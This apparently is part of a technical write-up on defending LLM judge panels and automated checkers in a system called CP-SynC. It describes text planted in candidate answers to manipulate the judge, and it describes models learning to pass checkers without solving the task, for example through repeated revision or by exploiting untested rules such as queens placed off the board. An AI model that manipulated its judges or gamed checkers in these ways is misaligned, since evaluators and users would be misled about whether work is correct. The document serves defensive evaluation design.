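Judges often prefer answers they wrote themselves, which is reasonable if those answers are better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used questions with known answers in mathematics, general knowledge and programming to separate good judgment from bias. Each of 11 judges compared its own answers with those of seven other models, in both orders and without seeing which model had written each one.

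Strong judges' preference for their own answers was mostly justified. In mathematics comparisons where exactly one answer was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 96.6% of the time when it preferred its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it chose that answer 86% of the time. Both figures can be high because its own answer was correct in most of these comparisons. Judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned longer before giving a verdict.

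*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that studies of self-preference often fail to separate it from differences in quality. Similarly, the 86% figure has two possible explanations: Qwen may have favored its own writing, or it may have believed its wrong answer and would have chosen the same answer from any model. Hiding the models' names can't correct either problem, since this experiment already hid them.

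In CP-SynC, one language model writes all the candidates and casts all the votes, so a preference for its own style doesn't favor any candidate, though a shared misreading still can. If a team adds candidates from a second model, the judges may also favor the ones their own model wrote.

### Text addressed to the judge

A candidate answer can also contain text meant to influence the verdict, such as instructions that the judge may mistake for part of its own prompt. A person could plant this text in material that the model copies into its answer. A model trained to get high scores from a judge could also learn to make claims that raise its score. This text appears because it influences the judge, unlike an accidental comment, so a small weakness in the judge can affect many candidates.

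Three judges built from one model offer little protection against planted text. Suppose some planted text sways one model 80% of the time and each of two other models 20% of the time. Even if the judges err independently, the text sways a majority of three judges built from the first model 89.6% of the time. With one judge from each model, it sways a majority 29.6% of the time. If the three judges built from the first model always react alike, the text sways them 80% of the time, the same as a single judge.

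*Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025) tested mixed panels directly and found them significantly harder to manipulate than panels with a single architecture. Attacks succeeded 15% to 27% of the time against five mixed models and 10% to 19% of the time against seven. Even the larger panel failed often enough that a system shouldn't rely on voting alone.

A team with only one model can at least prompt each judge to examine a different aspect of the answers. Guan and Du compared five such judges, covering aspects such as edge cases or domain knowledge, with five repetitions of a general question about which solution was better. On GPT-5.2's answers to problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the specialized judges reached 82.7% and the repeated question 69.3%. This shows that varied prompts can reduce ordinary errors, but Guan and Du didn't test manipulated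 candidates, and planted text that sways the model under one prompt may well sway it under the others.

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) examines two other kinds of defense. One scans the material for suspicious text and blocks it before the judge reads it. The other changes the judge's prompt, for example by clearly marking where the candidate begins and ends. A scanner that blocks a whole candidate is another hard gate and could remove a correct program because of one odd comment. Where possible, it is safer to remove only the comment and judge the rest.

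### Revising until a checker accepts

Comments in a candidate can't sway a program that tests only its output, but a model can still learn to pass the program's tests without doing the task. Repeated revision also makes a wrong answer more likely to get through, even if the checker stays the same. If a model revises a wrong candidate up to four times without correcting it, and each version has an independent 20% chance of passing, the checker will accept one of the five versions 67% of the time.

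Feedback makes the search more efficient. Suppose an N-Queens candidate contains an extra rule that leaves no valid arrangement. Letting the queens stand off the board could produce a solution, and the short checker shown in the section on CP-SynC would accept it because it never tests whether the queens are on the board. A model that can read the checker can see this gap. Training a model against checkers rewards it for passing them on many problems, so it could teach the model to exploit gaps that many checkers share.

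Song and Cohen show the checkers' code to the modeling agents during repair. This helps a modeling agent recognize a false complaint, but it also reveals what the checker doesn't test. Their experiments don't show whether any agents exploited those gaps.

One defense is to keep some checkers out of the repair loop and use them only to choose the final candidate. In the example above, a hidden checker with different gaps would still reject 80% of the wrong candidates, however often the model had revised them to pass the visible one. It would help much less if the same language model had written both checkers and left the same rule out of each. A hidden checker can also reject correct solutions, so its result should count as evidence and not automatically rule a candidate out. The checker also has to stay hidden, because if the system reports its results to the model and asks for another revision,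 the model can revise its answer to pass that checker too.

### Which defenses CP-SynC includes

CP-SynC's published design includes some of these defenses, mainly because of how it divides the work. The selection agents see numbered candidates without author labels or the modeling agents' explanations. But they read the code, and Song and Cohen don't describe removing comments from it.

| Defense | In CP-SynC's published design? | Cost of adding it |
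|---|---|---|
| Separate candidate order for each selection agent | not described | no extra model calls, but the system must translate the votes back to the original numbers |
| No author labels | yes | none |
| No comments in the code | not described | no extra model calls, but possibly a small loss of accuracy |
| Output judged apart from explanations | partly: checkers see only the solution, but selection agents also read the code | an extra call for each agent that first judges the solution alone |
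| Some checkers hidden from the modeling agents | no | one extra call per hidden checker if the three visible ones stay |
| Different language models on the panel | no | access to other models that judge constraint models well |

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system for solving abstract visual puzzles that, like CP-SynC, doesn't shuffle the candidates. It uses three judge runs with the candidates in a fixed order, which the paper lists as a limitation. In CP-SynC, order can also affect the result through ties, which go to the option that comes first. Shuffling the list for each agent and breaking ties at random would be the easiest changes to try. Adding two hidden checkers would raise the maximum number of calls in a round from 21 to 23.
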